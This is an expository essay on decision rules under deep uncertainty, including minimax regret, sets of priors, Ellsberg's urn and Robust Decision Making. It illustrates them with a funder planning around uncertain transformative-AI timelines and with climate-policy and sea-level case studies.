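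The least favourable prior moves because it depends on the payoffs, and a belief about arrival dates shouldn't. Someone who really gave Early a probability of 0.6 would still do so, and would now put everything into Sprint, which has an expected payoff of 18, compared with 16.4 for Hedge. Lim and Park (2026) make the general point in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that the prior supporting a minimax choice varies with the rule and the available options, whereas a Bayesian (someone who always reasons from a prior) uses the same prior for every problem.

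These choices seem to refute the descriptive claim, since only a probability of 0.6 justifies the split in the first table and only one third justifies the split in the second. But suppose the tables describe two grants that the funder must make today, with payoffs that depend on the same arrival date and add together. If she applies minimax regret to each grant separately, she gets 27.2 in total if AI comes Early and 15.2 if it comes Late. If she instead puts the whole first grant into Build and divides the second between Hedge (6/11) and Sprint (5/11), she gets about 28.7 and 16.7, which is about 1.5 points more in either case.

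When the funder treats both grants as one decision, minimax regret recommends the better pair, and a single prior of 5/11 on Early justifies it. So the theorem does matter for people who use these rules, because choices about the same futures that fit no common prior can add up to a sure loss. To avoid that loss, they need to plan the choices together. They still don't need an opinion about timelines, and the as-if prior will change again if a third grant is added. If the funder only ever faces one of the two tables, she has no such loss to avoid.

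How investors place their trades can matter in the same way. An investor who dislikes unknown odds may refuse to trade an asset over a wide range of prices, like the funder with her Early ticket. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, accept that no expected-utility maximiser behaves like this when investors know the price as they trade. But if investors must use limit orders, which are instructions to trade at a stated price or better, an observer can no longer distinguish this investor from an expected-utility maximiser. A limit order is a single plan made in advance for many possible prices, much as the joint decision covers both grants.

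### Should the funder accept the prior?

A Bayesian can grant that 0.6 isn't the funder's belief and then ask whether she would accept it as one. Suppose that, when asked, she gives Early a probability of 0.1. The minimax-regret split then has an expected payoff of 8.8, compared with 12.8 for Build. By choosing the split, she gives up 4 points on average to protect herself against a future she considers unlikely.

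Lim and Park use this question to test statistical rules. They find the least favourable prior, update it on the data, and ask whether it would be reasonable to act on the result. They apply the test to a case Stoye described in 2009, in which an old treatment has worked for 550 of 1,000 patients and a new one for 99 of 100. The minimax-regret rule scores each treatment by its number of successes minus half its number of patients. The old treatment scores 50 and the new one 49, so the rule selects the old treatment, although its success rate is 55% and the new one's is 99%. Under every least favourable prior for this problem, the two success rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points, but the data show a difference of 44 points, with a standard error below 2.

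The example is a little unfair, because the rule assumes that a fair coin assigns each patient to a treatment, and a fair coin would practically never split 1,100 patients into groups of 1,000 and 100. But Lim and Park also find by simulation that the rule conflicts with an ordinary significance test fairly often in more typical samples, especially when success rates are close to 0 or 1.

They also describe a policy-maker with two studies of the same policy, each with a standard error of 1. The first study finds an effect of 5, and the true effect in her population may differ from that in the study's population by up to 2. The second finds an effect of −0.05, and the difference may be up to 1. If she follows minimax regret, she ignores the first study and rejects the policy. But the first study points to a benefit of about 1 even after she subtracts 2 for the difference between populations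 and 1.96 for sampling error.

The usual defence of minimax regret is that it is for people without a credible prior, and that anyone who has one should use it. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) accepts averaging over a credible prior, but notes that people often have none. It recommends maximum regret in those cases because it measures how much they could lose through ignorance. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler went further in a 2009 article, whose abstract appears in the blog post *All statistical conclusions require assumptions* (2019). They argued that without information any choice of prior is arbitrary, and that it can be more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise.

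On this view the funder can decline to answer the Bayesian's question. She chose her split because it makes her regret 4.8 whenever AI arrives, whatever the probabilities, and not because she thought Early had a probability of 0.6. The theorem doesn't give her a better reason to choose something else. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, observes that nearly everyone agrees on ruling out dominated options, but that there is "no clearly best way to choose among undominated actions". In the original table, Sprint, Hedge and Build are each best under some prior, so the theorem rules out none of them.

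This defence works for a funder who has no view about the odds, but not for the medical example, where the evidence plainly contradicts the as-if prior, or for a funder who would put Early at one in ten if asked. For people who only half trust their prior, *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) offers a compromise. The user sets a weight λ between 0, which gives the minimax-regret rule, and 1, which gives the best rule under her prior. The resulting rule achieves at least a fraction λ of the improvement in average regret that she would get by trusting her prior completely. She still has to supply one prior, and a funder may be sure that 0.6 is too high without having a single number to replace it.

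## What if you hold a set of probability distributions instead of one?

A funder who can't settle on one probability for Early can give a range, such as 0.2 to 0.5. With only two futures, each number in that range determines a complete prior, so she holds a set of priors. Philosophers and statisticians also call this having imprecise probabilities. The range matches the gap between her buying and selling prices for the Early ticket.

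### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument for such sets comes from a thought experiment in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and you choose first between bets I and II and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
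| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer I to II and also prefer IV to III, and no single prior fits both preferences. Someone with a prior would prefer I to II only if she thought red more likely than black, and would prefer IV to III only if she thought black more likely than red, since III and IV both pay on yellow. These preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because yellow gives the same result within each pair and so should not affect either choice.

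Rules that use no probabilities do not explain the pattern either. As Ellsberg points out, the two bets in each pair have the same best payoff, the same worst payoff and the same regrets, though the regrets fall on different colours. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret would all leave you indifferent, as would giving the three colours equal weight.

Ellsberg thought that people were responding to the quality of their information. You know that red has a probability of exactly 1/3, but black could have any probability from 0 to 2/3. He called this lack of reliable information "ambiguity", and expected to find it in the results of research and development or the performance of a new president.

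Ellsberg collected his answers informally, from colleagues among others. Some people kept to the axioms, and others changed their minds once they saw that their choices conflicted with them. But a number of thoughtful people reconsidered and stood by their choices, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last asked him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that many subjects in later experiments chose the same way, though some studies found the pattern less common than people usually assume.

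The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein gave a less flattering explanation in 2009. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet on a hidden mixture may have rigged it, so people learn to avoid such bets and keep avoiding them in the laboratory. If that is right, the habit is a poor guide for the funder, since nobody is choosing the arrival date of transformative AI in order to win money from her.

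The choices at least avoid the kind of loss that the funder suffered when she treated two grants separately. On the same draw, I and IV together pay exactly $100 whatever the colour, and so do II and III. The urn is therefore a harder case for the descriptive claim than the two grants were, because people stand by a pattern of choices that no single prior justifies, and the pattern doesn't lead to a certain loss.

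### Judging a plan by its lowest expected payoff

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) proposed a rule that does fit the pattern. For each plan, you find the lowest expected utility under any prior in your set, then choose the plan for which that figure is highest. In the urn example, the lowest expected payoffs are about $33 for I, $0 for II, $33 for III and $67 for IV, so you choose I over II and IV over III.

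They derived the rule from conditions on preferences, as Savage had derived expected utility, and published the result in 1989. They kept his requirement that a person can compare any two plans, but weakened the condition that corresponds to the sure-thing principle. If the funder prefers one plan to another, she must still prefer it after mixing both with the same guaranteed payoff. Her preference may change if she mixes both with a third uncertain plan, because that plan may offset the risks of one and not the other. They also required that a mixture of two equally good plans is never worse than either, which is the last of the four requirements that divided Milnor's rules.

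These conditions, together with some routine ones, hold exactly when the person ranks plans by their lowest expected utility over some set of priors. Unless she is indifferent between all plans, her preferences determine that set uniquely, provided it includes its own edges and all averages of its members. The rule is ordinary expected utility if the set contains one prior, and Wald's maximin if it contains every possible prior.

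The result for the funder's original three plans depends on how wide the set of distributions is. The table shows the range of expected payoffs for two sets.

| Plan | Early between 0.2 and 0.6 | Early between 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 2 to 6 | 2 to 8 |
| Hedge | 5.6 to 6.8 | 5.6 to 7.4 |
| Build | 6.8 to 11.6 | 4.4 to 11.6 |

With the narrower set, maxmin expected utility picks Build, whose lowest figure is 6.8 against 5.6 for Hedge. With the wider set it picks Hedge, at 5.6 against 4.4. The choice switches when the upper edge passes 0.7. More generally, as long as the lower edge is below about 0.71, she chooses Build when four times the upper edge plus the lower edge is less than 3, and Hedge when it is more. Only the edges of the set therefore affect the choice, and they determine it in place of a prior.

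The exact edges of her set matter less if she can divide her budget. If the set extends on both sides of 0.6, the probability at which Hedge and Build are equally good, she puts 4/5 into Hedge and 1/5 into Build. This is the maximin split from before, and it yields 6.8 no matter when AI arrives. The split is the same whether the set runs from 0.5 to 0.7 or from 0 to 1. If the whole set lies below 0.6, she puts everything into Build. So she only needs to know whether 0.6 is inside her set, which is much easier than saying where the set ends.

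### Rules that leave the choice open

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule that stays closer to expected utility. A plan is permissible if it is best under at least one prior in the set. In the funder's case, Build is best when Early has a probability below 0.6, Hedge is best from 0.6 to about 0.71, and Sprint is best above that. If her probabilities for Early range from 0.2 to 0.8, Levi's rule permits all three. If they range from 0.2 to 0.6, the rule permits Build, with Hedge tied at 0.6.

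Maximality, a rule that the statistician Peter Walley favoured, is more permissive than Levi's. It excludes a plan only if a single other plan has a higher expected payoff under every prior in the set. Suppose a flat compromise that pays 5 in both futures replaces Hedge, and the set runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Maxmin expected utility selects the compromise, because its lowest expected payoff is 5, against 4.4 for Build and 2 for Sprint. Maximality permits it, because neither Build nor Sprint beats it under every prior. Levi's rule excludes it, because no prior makes it best. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives a similar example with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. Maxmin expected utility selects a bet that pays 2.35 either way, although at each possible chance of heads at least one other bet has a higher expected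 payoff.

The funder may complain that a rule permitting all three plans has not helped her. Its defenders reply that being undecided is sometimes the right response to poor evidence, and is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent between Sprint and Build, adding 0.1 to Sprint's payoff in each future would make her choose Sprint. If her set of probabilities runs from 0.2 to 0.8, the same addition doesn't decide it, because Build is still far better at one end of the range and Sprint at the other. This describes her state of mind fairly well, but she still has to commit a budget, and she will need something outside the rule to choose between the plans.

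Levi's rule also does not by itself explain the choices most people make with Ellsberg's urn. It permits I and IV, the pair most people choose, but it equally permits II and III. Explaining their preference for the first pair requires the further assumption that they dislike ambiguity, which is built into maxmin expected utility.

### Starting from a reference model, or weighting the priors

In their version of robust control, the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent build the set around a reference model that the decision-maker only partly trusts. She considers every model within a fixed distance of it and picks the plan with the best worst-case result across these models. Hansen and Sargent measure distance by relative entropy, the sum over futures of q × ln(q/p), where p is a future's probability in the reference model and q is its probability in the other model. Relative entropy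 is small when it would take a lot of data to tell the two models apart.

Suppose the funder's reference probability for Early is 0.4. A distance of 0.1 allows probabilities from about 0.19 to 0.62, and she chooses Build. A distance of 0.3 allows about 0.06 to 0.78, and she chooses Hedge. Hansen and Sargent advise setting the distance so that the available data could not easily rule out the rival models. This is sensible for an economy with decades of quarterly figures, but the funder has no record of past arrivals of transformative AI. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, lists robust control among the recent ways of handling ambiguity in models that combine climate and economics. Robust control still requires a prior, because the user has to supply a reference distribution before she can consider departures from it.

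Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji ask for still more information. In their smooth model, the funder gives each prior a weight, and scores a plan as

V = Σ μ(p) × φ(expected payoff under p)

Here μ(p) is the weight on prior p, and φ is a curve that rises more slowly as payoffs increase, so a loss under one prior counts for more than an equal gain under another. Suppose she puts half the weight on a probability of 0.2 and half on 0.8. Build's expected payoffs are then 11.6 and 4.4, and Hedge's are 5.6 and 7.4. If φ is the square root, Build scores 2.75 and Hedge 2.54. If φ is −1/x², which penalizes low payoffs much more heavily, Hedge scores higher.

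Mogensen and Thorstad revive Savage's general objection to putting probabilities on probabilities and use it against robust methods. Anyone who can weight the priors can average them into a single prior, which is 0.5 in this example. If φ is a straight line, the smooth model reduces to expected utility at 0.5, and the decision-maker chooses Build. A curved φ prevents this reduction, so the model can still account for Ellsberg's choices. But someone who cannot give one probability for Early is unlikely to find it easier to give a distribution over such probabilities and a curve for how much she dislikes not knowing.

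### Two bets in a row

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. His argument uses a pair of bets, adapted here to the funder with the Stanford Encyclopedia's stakes. Bet A costs her 10 if AI comes Early and pays 15 if it comes Late. Bet B costs her 10 if it comes Late and pays 15 if it comes Early. A bookmaker offers her A and then B, and she knows in advance that she will be offered both. If she takes both, she gains 5 for certain. If her probabilities for Early range from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet on its own has an expected payoff anywhere from −5 to 10, so she seems free to refuse both and gain nothing. Someone with a single prior would never refuse both, because at least one bet is favourable whatever the probability of Early. Elga claimed that no plausible rule for sets of priors could forbid refusing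 both.

A funder who uses maxmin expected utility and thinks one step ahead does not make this mistake. If she has already accepted A, adding B turns a possible expected loss of 5 into a certain gain of 5, so she will accept B. If she has refused A, she will also refuse B. She is therefore choosing between a certain 5 and nothing when the bookmaker offers A, and she accepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics, including Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* (2014), pointed out that some rules forbid refusing both bets, and Elga conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012).

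Levi's rule does worse. It lets her refuse A, because at a probability of 0.8 it is best to refuse A and wait for B. It then lets her refuse B, because B is unfavourable at 0.2. Each refusal is best under some prior, but no single prior makes it best to refuse both. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong. They think a reasonable rule may permit refusing both bets so long as it does not require it. This is a little too lenient, since she knew about both bets and could have accepted them for a sure gain of 5. The remedy that worked for the two grants is better. If she chooses a plan for both bets at the outset and keeps to it, Levi's rule forbids refusing both, because accepting both is better in either future.

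People still use this argument. A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, cited Elga as a reason to dismiss the claim that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action over another, because that claim depends on imprecise probabilities. But Elga's bets show at most that some ways of choosing with a set of distributions are bad, and someone can accept that and still have no precise probability to offer.

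### Paying to avoid information

Maxmin expected utility has a more serious problem when you learn something between choices. In the urn example, you prefer IV under this rule, because its lowest expected payoff is $67 and III's is $33. Suppose that before you choose, someone who has seen the ball offers to tell you whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets pay. If it isn't, III pays only on red and IV only on black. After you update every prior in your set, red has a probability of at least 1/3 but black might have a probability of 0, so you now choose III.

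You would therefore start out preferring IV and switch to III if you heard that the ball was not yellow. If you heard that it was yellow, you would have no reason to prefer either. You can foresee that hearing the answer would leave you with III, so you would pay up to about $33 not to be told. This never happens to someone with a single prior. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information cannot lower her expected payoff, since she can always ignore it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein used such cases, in which people avoid information or let sunk costs sway them, to argue that Ellsberg's choices are not rational.

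You could avoid the problem by committing to IV before you hear the answer, but you would give up the freedom to change your mind. Without a way to commit, you could enlarge the set until your choices agree over time, by combining every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance that a non-yellow ball is red. You would then prefer III from the start. But some of the added priors give red a probability of only 1/9, when you know it is 1/3. For a funder who expects to learn about AI timelines year by year, this trade-off is a more practical worry than Elga's bookmaker.

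Information can also make a set wider. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, someone takes a claim about which you know nothing, writes whichever of the claim and its denial is true on the heads side of a fair coin, writes the other on the tails side, and paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability for heads is exactly 1/2. The coin then lands with the claim facing up. If you were confident that the claim was true, this would be strong evidence of heads, and if you were confident that it was false, strong evidence of tails. Since your set includes both opinions, your probability for heads now runs from 0 to 1. The same happens if the denial faces up. This looks absurd for one person, but it would be ordinary for a committee whose members disagreed about the claim, since each would update correctly and they would end up further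 apart on heads. Still, a maxmin user who would have paid $50 for a $100 bet on heads before the toss will pay nothing for it after seeing either side.

### Where the edges come from

People usually object to a precise prior because nobody can defend 0.75 over 0.7497, but someone who states a range has two such numbers to defend. A critic can ask the funder why her range stops at 0.65 and not at 0.75, and if the lower limit is 0.2, the choice between Build and Hedge depends on which upper limit she uses.

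The contents of Ellsberg's urn fix the edges of the set, so the edges are not arbitrary. Disagreement can also fix them, as when the seven trustees give Early probabilities from 0.2 to 0.6. Levi thought that a set represents a divided group better than an average does, and there is a mathematical reason to agree. When the members differ in both their probabilities and their values, no compromise between them is guaranteed to respect every preference they all share. Ramsey and Savage left out disagreement, which is half of deep uncertainty, and sets of priors handle it well.

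But if an eighth trustee joins and says 0.8, maxmin expected utility moves the board from Build to Hedge, even if she has little reason for her view. National Grid's planners had the same problem with extreme scenarios. Mogensen and Thorstad object that this rule and a version of Hurwicz's rule for sets both give extreme priors too much influence. They imagine two tax policies that do about equally well if markets work as in the textbook and about equally badly if markets fail. One policy does much better in the cases between, but that advantage doesn't count under a rule that uses only the extreme priors. Their alternative is to count how many priors favour a plan, which requires some way to measure how many there are.

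Ellsberg suggested combining a best estimate with the worst case, and giving the estimate more weight the more one trusts it. Suppose the funder's best estimate for Early is 0.4 and her set runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Build has an expected payoff of 9.2 at her estimate and 4.4 in the worst case, while Hedge has 6.2 at her estimate and 5.6 in the worst case. She chooses Build if the weight on her estimate is above about 0.29. An outlying trustee has less influence under this rule, but the funder has to supply a best estimate and a weight as well as a set.

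The funder still has to choose edges, because admitting every probability from 0 to 1 takes her back to plain maximin and stops her learning. Ordinary evidence can't shift a prior that gives Early a probability of 0 or 1, so the updated set still runs from 0 to 1 however much evidence she sees. Walley accepted this as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and recommended slightly narrower sets. If the funder starts with 0.01 to 0.99 and sees evidence ten times as likely if AI is coming Early as if it isn't, her lower edge rises to about 0.09.

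The exact bounds of the set cause the least trouble when the choice does not depend on them. A funder whose probabilities for Early run from 0.2 to 0.55 can't say whether Early or Late is more likely, so she is deeply uncertain even in the strict sense. She can still choose without ranking the two futures, because Build is best whenever the probability of Early is below 0.6. Build is therefore best under every prior in her set, and maxmin expected utility, Levi's rule and maximality all select it.

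## How does Robust Decision Making work, step by step?

The funder's threshold was 0.6, the probability of Early at which Build stops being her best plan. Analysts use Robust Decision Making (RDM) to look for such thresholds in problems far too large for a two-column table. The analyst starts with a plan, uses a computer model to find the conditions under which it fails, and only then asks whether those conditions are likely enough to justify a different plan.

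The method grew out of a dispute at RAND in the early 1980s over computer simulations of combat. When Britain sent a task force to the Falkland Islands in April 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers had about two months and knew which forces each side had, but they declined, saying their models offered insight and not predictions. The sceptics questioned how useful such insight was. In 1993 Steve Bankes of RAND proposed exploratory modelling, a way to use models that cannot predict. You run the model under many sets of assumptions and see what follows from each, without claiming that any of them is true. You might learn, for example, that a plan fails whenever two particular assumptions hold together.

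### The procedure

An RDM analysis, as described by Lempert (2014), in *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, is a loop that the analyst and the decision-makers go round together:

1. They list their goals, the plans open to them and the things they are unsure of, and they choose a model that works out how well each plan meets the goals.
2. The analyst sets a range for each uncertain input and draws many combinations of values from those ranges. Each combination is one future.
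3. The analyst runs every plan in every future and records its payoff, or its regret.
4. The analyst searches the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a plan meets its goals from those in which it doesn't.
5. The decision-makers compare the plans under those conditions, change a plan or add a new one, and go back to an earlier step. They stop when they settle on a plan.

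In the first step, nobody has to agree on the value of a disputed input. If two trustees disagree about a scientific theory, or about how much money a life is worth, the analyst treats the disputed point as one more uncertain input, and both trustees can find their view among the futures. Lempert calls this "agree-on-decisions", whereas the usual approach is to agree on assumptions first. He argues that when a recommendation rests on a forecast, opponents will attack the forecast, which may be harder to defend than the policy.

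Analysts often choose the futures with a Latin hypercube sample. This splits each input's range into as many equal slices as there are futures and uses each slice once, so a few hundred runs cover every range evenly. Sampling evenly is a way to search the ranges and doesn't require assuming that all values are equally likely. But scoring a plan by the number of futures in which it succeeds comes close to making that assumption.

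### Finding the conditions under which a plan fails

The fourth step is called scenario discovery. Suppose an analyst tests the funder's Build plan with two uncertain inputs, again with invented numbers. Transformative AI arrives in some year from 1 to 20, and new institutions take 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 years to mature. Combining these gives 100 futures. Build fails if AI arrives in or before the year the institutions mature, which happens in 30 of the 100.

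A list of failures is hard to interpret when there are a dozen inputs. Scenario discovery replaces the list with a "box", a short description that puts limits on a few of the inputs. Lempert gives three measures of a good box. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. Density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. Interpretability is how easily people can understand the box, which analysts usually judge by the number of limits.

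| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI within 10 years | 50 | 30 | 100% | 60% |
| AI within 6 years | 30 | 24 | 80% | 80% |
| AI within 8 years, and institutions take at least 4 | 32 | 26 | 87% | 81% |
| AI within 6 years, and institutions take at least 6 | 18 | 18 | 60% | 100% |

A common algorithm for finding boxes is the Patient Rule Induction Method. It starts with a box that holds every future and repeatedly shaves a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal raises density most. In this example, density starts at 30%. The five futures in which AI arrives in year 20 include no failures, so removing them raises density to about 32%. After the slices for years 20 down to 11 are removed, density is 60% and coverage is still 100%. Every remaining slice contains at least one failure, so raising density further lowers coverage,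 and the analyst has to decide where to stop. The box in the third row has higher density and coverage than the one in the second row, but it takes two conditions to describe instead of one.

The funder can now try to repair the plan. If she hires experienced staff and every institution matures in half the time, Build fails in 15 futures instead of 30. Halving the number of failures doesn't necessarily halve the risk, because nobody has claimed that the 100 futures are equally likely. The staff also cost money that she could otherwise spend on more institutions if AI comes late. The analyst would run the new plan, look for the box that describes its remaining failures, and let her decide whether the repair is worth the price.

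### Carbon taxes, technology subsidies or both

An early study in this style was about climate policy. A government can tax carbon emissions or subsidise cleaner technology. Economists generally favour the tax, unless early buyers of a new technology help other people in ways the market doesn't reward, such as by lowering its price or showing that it works. In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked when a government should add a subsidy to a tax, given that nobody knew how large those benefits were.

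They built an agent-based model, which simulates many separate decision-makers and adds up what they do. Each agent was a producer choosing between high-emission energy such as coal, medium-emission energy such as natural gas, and low-emission energy such as renewables or new nuclear power. Agents judged a technology by its expected cost and performance, and learned about performance from their own experience and from other agents who had used it. They differed in how they weighed cost against performance and in how much they disliked risk. The cost of a technology fell as more agents adopted it:

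C(N) = C(0) × N<sup>−β</sup>

Here C(0) is the cost of the first unit, N is the number of units adopted so far, and β sets how fast the cost falls. At a β of 0.2, each doubling of N cuts the cost by about 13%. For low-emission technologies, Robalino and Lempert vary β from 0 (no reduction) to 0.6 (about 34% per doubling).

The model had more than 40 parameters, and they thought the information was too poor to support probability distributions for the key ones. They set ranges instead, and kept only combinations of values with which the model reproduced the energy markets and emissions of the mid-1990s. They also required that no technology grow from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years, a limit that allowed faster growth than the historical record shows. A computer search found 1,611 combinations that passed. Although all of them fit the same recent data, their projected emissions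 for the following century varied by more than a factor of ten.

They compared three policies, each with rules for when it would change. The first was a tax that started at $100 per ton of carbon, rose by 5% a year, and dropped back to its starting level if the world economy shrank. The second was a subsidy that paid 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended permanently once that technology had half the market, or after 15 years if the technology still had less than a fifth. The third policy combined the tax and the subsidy.

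The uncertain inputs were too many to examine together, so Robalino and Lempert ran a regression to find which ones did most to determine whether low-emission technology would have over 20% of the market in 2045. They chose four:

- how fast its cost fell with adoption
- how much agents learned from one another
- how much agents disliked risk
- how widely their preferences varied

They added a fifth input, the damage done by climate change. They then ran the policies on a grid of values for these five inputs and held the rest at their averages. So they used the 1,611 futures mainly to find the decisive inputs, and used the grid to compare the policies.

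They measured each policy's regret as its shortfall in world output from 1995 to 2045, compared with the best of the three policies at the same point on the grid. The tax alone did best in what they call the classical world, where agents are much alike and learn little from each other, and costs fall little. When the differences between agents, the learning and the fall in costs were larger, the combined policy did better and also made output less variable. They found no case in which the subsidy alone was a workable response.

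Variety among the agents mattered because it meant that some were keen to try a new technology. The subsidy gets them to adopt early, and the rest benefit from lower prices and better information. Risk aversion had a less obvious effect. With moderate values for the other inputs, the combined policy did better than the tax when risk aversion was very low or very high, and the tax did better in between. Agents who hardly mind risk will adopt anyway, so a subsidy speeds them up cheaply. If agents are very cautious, a few bad early experiences can delay adoption for years, and a more expensive subsidy may be worth paying to get it started.

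Robalino and Lempert considered probabilities only after these steps. They "proceed backwards" and ask "what likelihoods would cause a decision-maker to prefer one policy to another?" They found that the combined policy was better if policy-makers gave odds of about one to two (a probability of about one third) that the benefits from early adopters were important. Two governments that put this probability at 40% and 90% could adopt the same policy despite disagreeing about the economy, because both estimates are above one third.

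Calculating the threshold required some probability judgements. They divided the non-classical worlds into five grades and gave each the same weight, and they weighted the two higher levels of climate damage equally too. They also had to judge which side of the threshold the real world was on. A β of about 0.1 was enough to justify the subsidy if agents varied and disliked risk, and an earlier estimate for gas turbines was six times that. From this and similar evidence, they described the conditions for using subsidies as "likely to be met". Their recommendation therefore depends on a rough judgement of likelihood, though they only needed to decide whether the likelihood was above or below one third.

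Finally, they searched about 5,000 more points across the full set of inputs for counter-examples. Outside the classical region, the tax alone was the better policy when agents learned nothing from one another, when they learned little and had identical preferences, or when energy costs had no effect on growth. At some other points the results varied so much by chance that Robalino and Lempert couldn't tell which policy was better. They admit that their account of how agents learn is almost certainly a poor picture of real networks. In an earlier version of the model, where climate damage depended on each year's emissions instead of on accumulated carbon dioxide, the combined policy looked less attractive. This dependence on the model is a general limit of the method, because varying a model's inputs tests a plan only against mistakes that the model can represent.

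### Rising seas at the Port of Los Angeles

The flood case Lempert describes comes from his 2012 study with Ryan Sriver and Klaus Keller. The Port of Los Angeles upgrades its container terminals every few decades, and during an upgrade it can protect a terminal against an extra metre or so of sea-level rise quite cheaply. If it doesn't, and the sea rises faster than expected, it may have to replace the terminal early. The researchers asked whether the port should pay for the protection at the next upgrade.

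The analysts treated each input according to how well it was understood. They gave the costs and the discount rate fixed values, and they fitted a probability distribution for the well-understood part of sea-level rise to past measurements. Only five inputs had ranges without probabilities: the size and the timing of a sudden acceleration in sea-level rise, the change in storm surges, the lifetime of the terminal, and the yearly chance of flooding that the port's managers would accept. So an RDM analyst can use probabilities from the beginning wherever the evidence supports them.

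The analysts simulated 500 futures, and protecting the terminal paid for itself in about a third of them. In a few, it saved up to 20 times its cost. Scenario discovery showed that protection tended to pay for itself when three conditions occurred together: the terminal stayed in use for at least 50 years, storm surges became markedly worse, and the sea rose by roughly two metres by 2100.

Next they worked out how likely this combination would have to be for protection to break even. If protection saves an average of G when the conditions hold and loses an average of L when they don't, the break-even probability is L / (G + L). They calculated 7%, weighting all futures inside the box equally and all futures outside it equally. A different weighting within each group would change G and L, and therefore the break-even probability.

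The port therefore needed to know only whether the three conditions together were more likely than 7%, not the full distribution over future sea levels. From two expert assessments, the researchers estimated a 14% to 16% chance of the required sea-level rise. Protection would then be worth its cost only if the chance of the other two conditions both holding was at least about 44% to 50%. (Lempert gives roughly 67%, which doesn't follow from his other figures.) The conclusion is probably the same with either number, because none of the port's terminals had lasted 50 years and little evidence supported such a large increase in storm surges. Lempert judged that the port could reasonably leave this terminal unprotected, even though protection would add only about 1% to the cost of the upgrade.

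The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the conditions, which is correct only if they are independent. Independence seems doubtful for sea level and storms, since a warmer climate could worsen both. A planner who suspected a link would want a joint estimate, which is harder for climate scientists to provide than a separate probability for each.

For the port, the analysis supported making no change, but elsewhere analysts have used the method to change plans. A version of it helped four neighbouring cities in North Carolina replace fixed rules for running their water supplies with triggers based on the current risk of failure. Lempert also credits RDM with helping large groups with conflicting interests agree on plans for the Colorado River basin and the Louisiana coast.

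### Framing a decision and choosing a plan

Neither of these studies uses a rule to pick the best plan from a table. Lempert writes that methods of this kind "aim not to provide a single 'best' solution". In Helgeson's terms, RDM mostly helps people structure a decision, by drawing up the table, and leaves the choice to them. Scenario discovery supplies the table's columns, revising the plans adds new rows, and each round can change both.

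The funder would benefit from this, since she divided the future at five years only for simplicity. In the invented example, the analyst could give her a column for futures in which AI arrives within eight years and institutions take at least four to mature. That column contains most of the futures in which Build would perform poorly, so it is relevant to her decision.

Helgeson notes that this has drawbacks. A coarse column groups futures with quite different results, so it is harder to say how good or bad a plan would be in that column. The division also suits the plan the analyst began with and may suit other plans less well. A box built around Build's failures would be of little use for judging Sprint, which does badly when AI arrives late.

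RDM helps structure the decision, but this doesn't fully answer the claim that planners need probabilities, because decision-makers still have to choose a plan at the end. If one plan does best under all the conditions the analyst has found, they can choose it. Otherwise they must either judge how likely the failure conditions are or use a rule such as minimax regret. Both studies ended with a judgement of likelihood. RDM does refute the procedural claim that one must state a prior before starting to calculate, since the analysts found the decisive conditions and a threshold before asking how likely those conditions were. The two studies are much more consistent with the practical claim that people need a rough sense of the odds.

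RDM's supporters also hope for benefits that don't depend on the final choice. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that methods like RDM can repair broken conversations between experts, decision-makers and the public. Running everyone's assumptions through the same model may well help people see what they are arguing about. We would need evidence from the results of their decisions to know whether they then decide better.

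### Recent uses, and the gap in AI policy

Researchers are still applying RDM to new fields. In 2025, Mangin and colleagues used it to evaluate state support for nuclear programmes in Britain. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) applies it to green urban design and its effect on stress, and presents this as the first use of RDM in that area. The study's policies are fixed and should be good enough across many futures, without the monitoring and later adjustment that RDM analysts often include.

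In AI policy, people have recommended RDM more than they have used it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's guide to the method and the British nuclear study. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes RDM as a way for governments to decide which emergency capabilities to build. Planning for a broad set of AI scenarios would identify far more useful capabilities than any government could afford. The paper suggests giving priority to those that are valuable in many futures and those that protect against the worst futures at low cost, then revisiting the list when conditions cross signposts agreed in advance. It doesn't report a model or a set of simulated futures.

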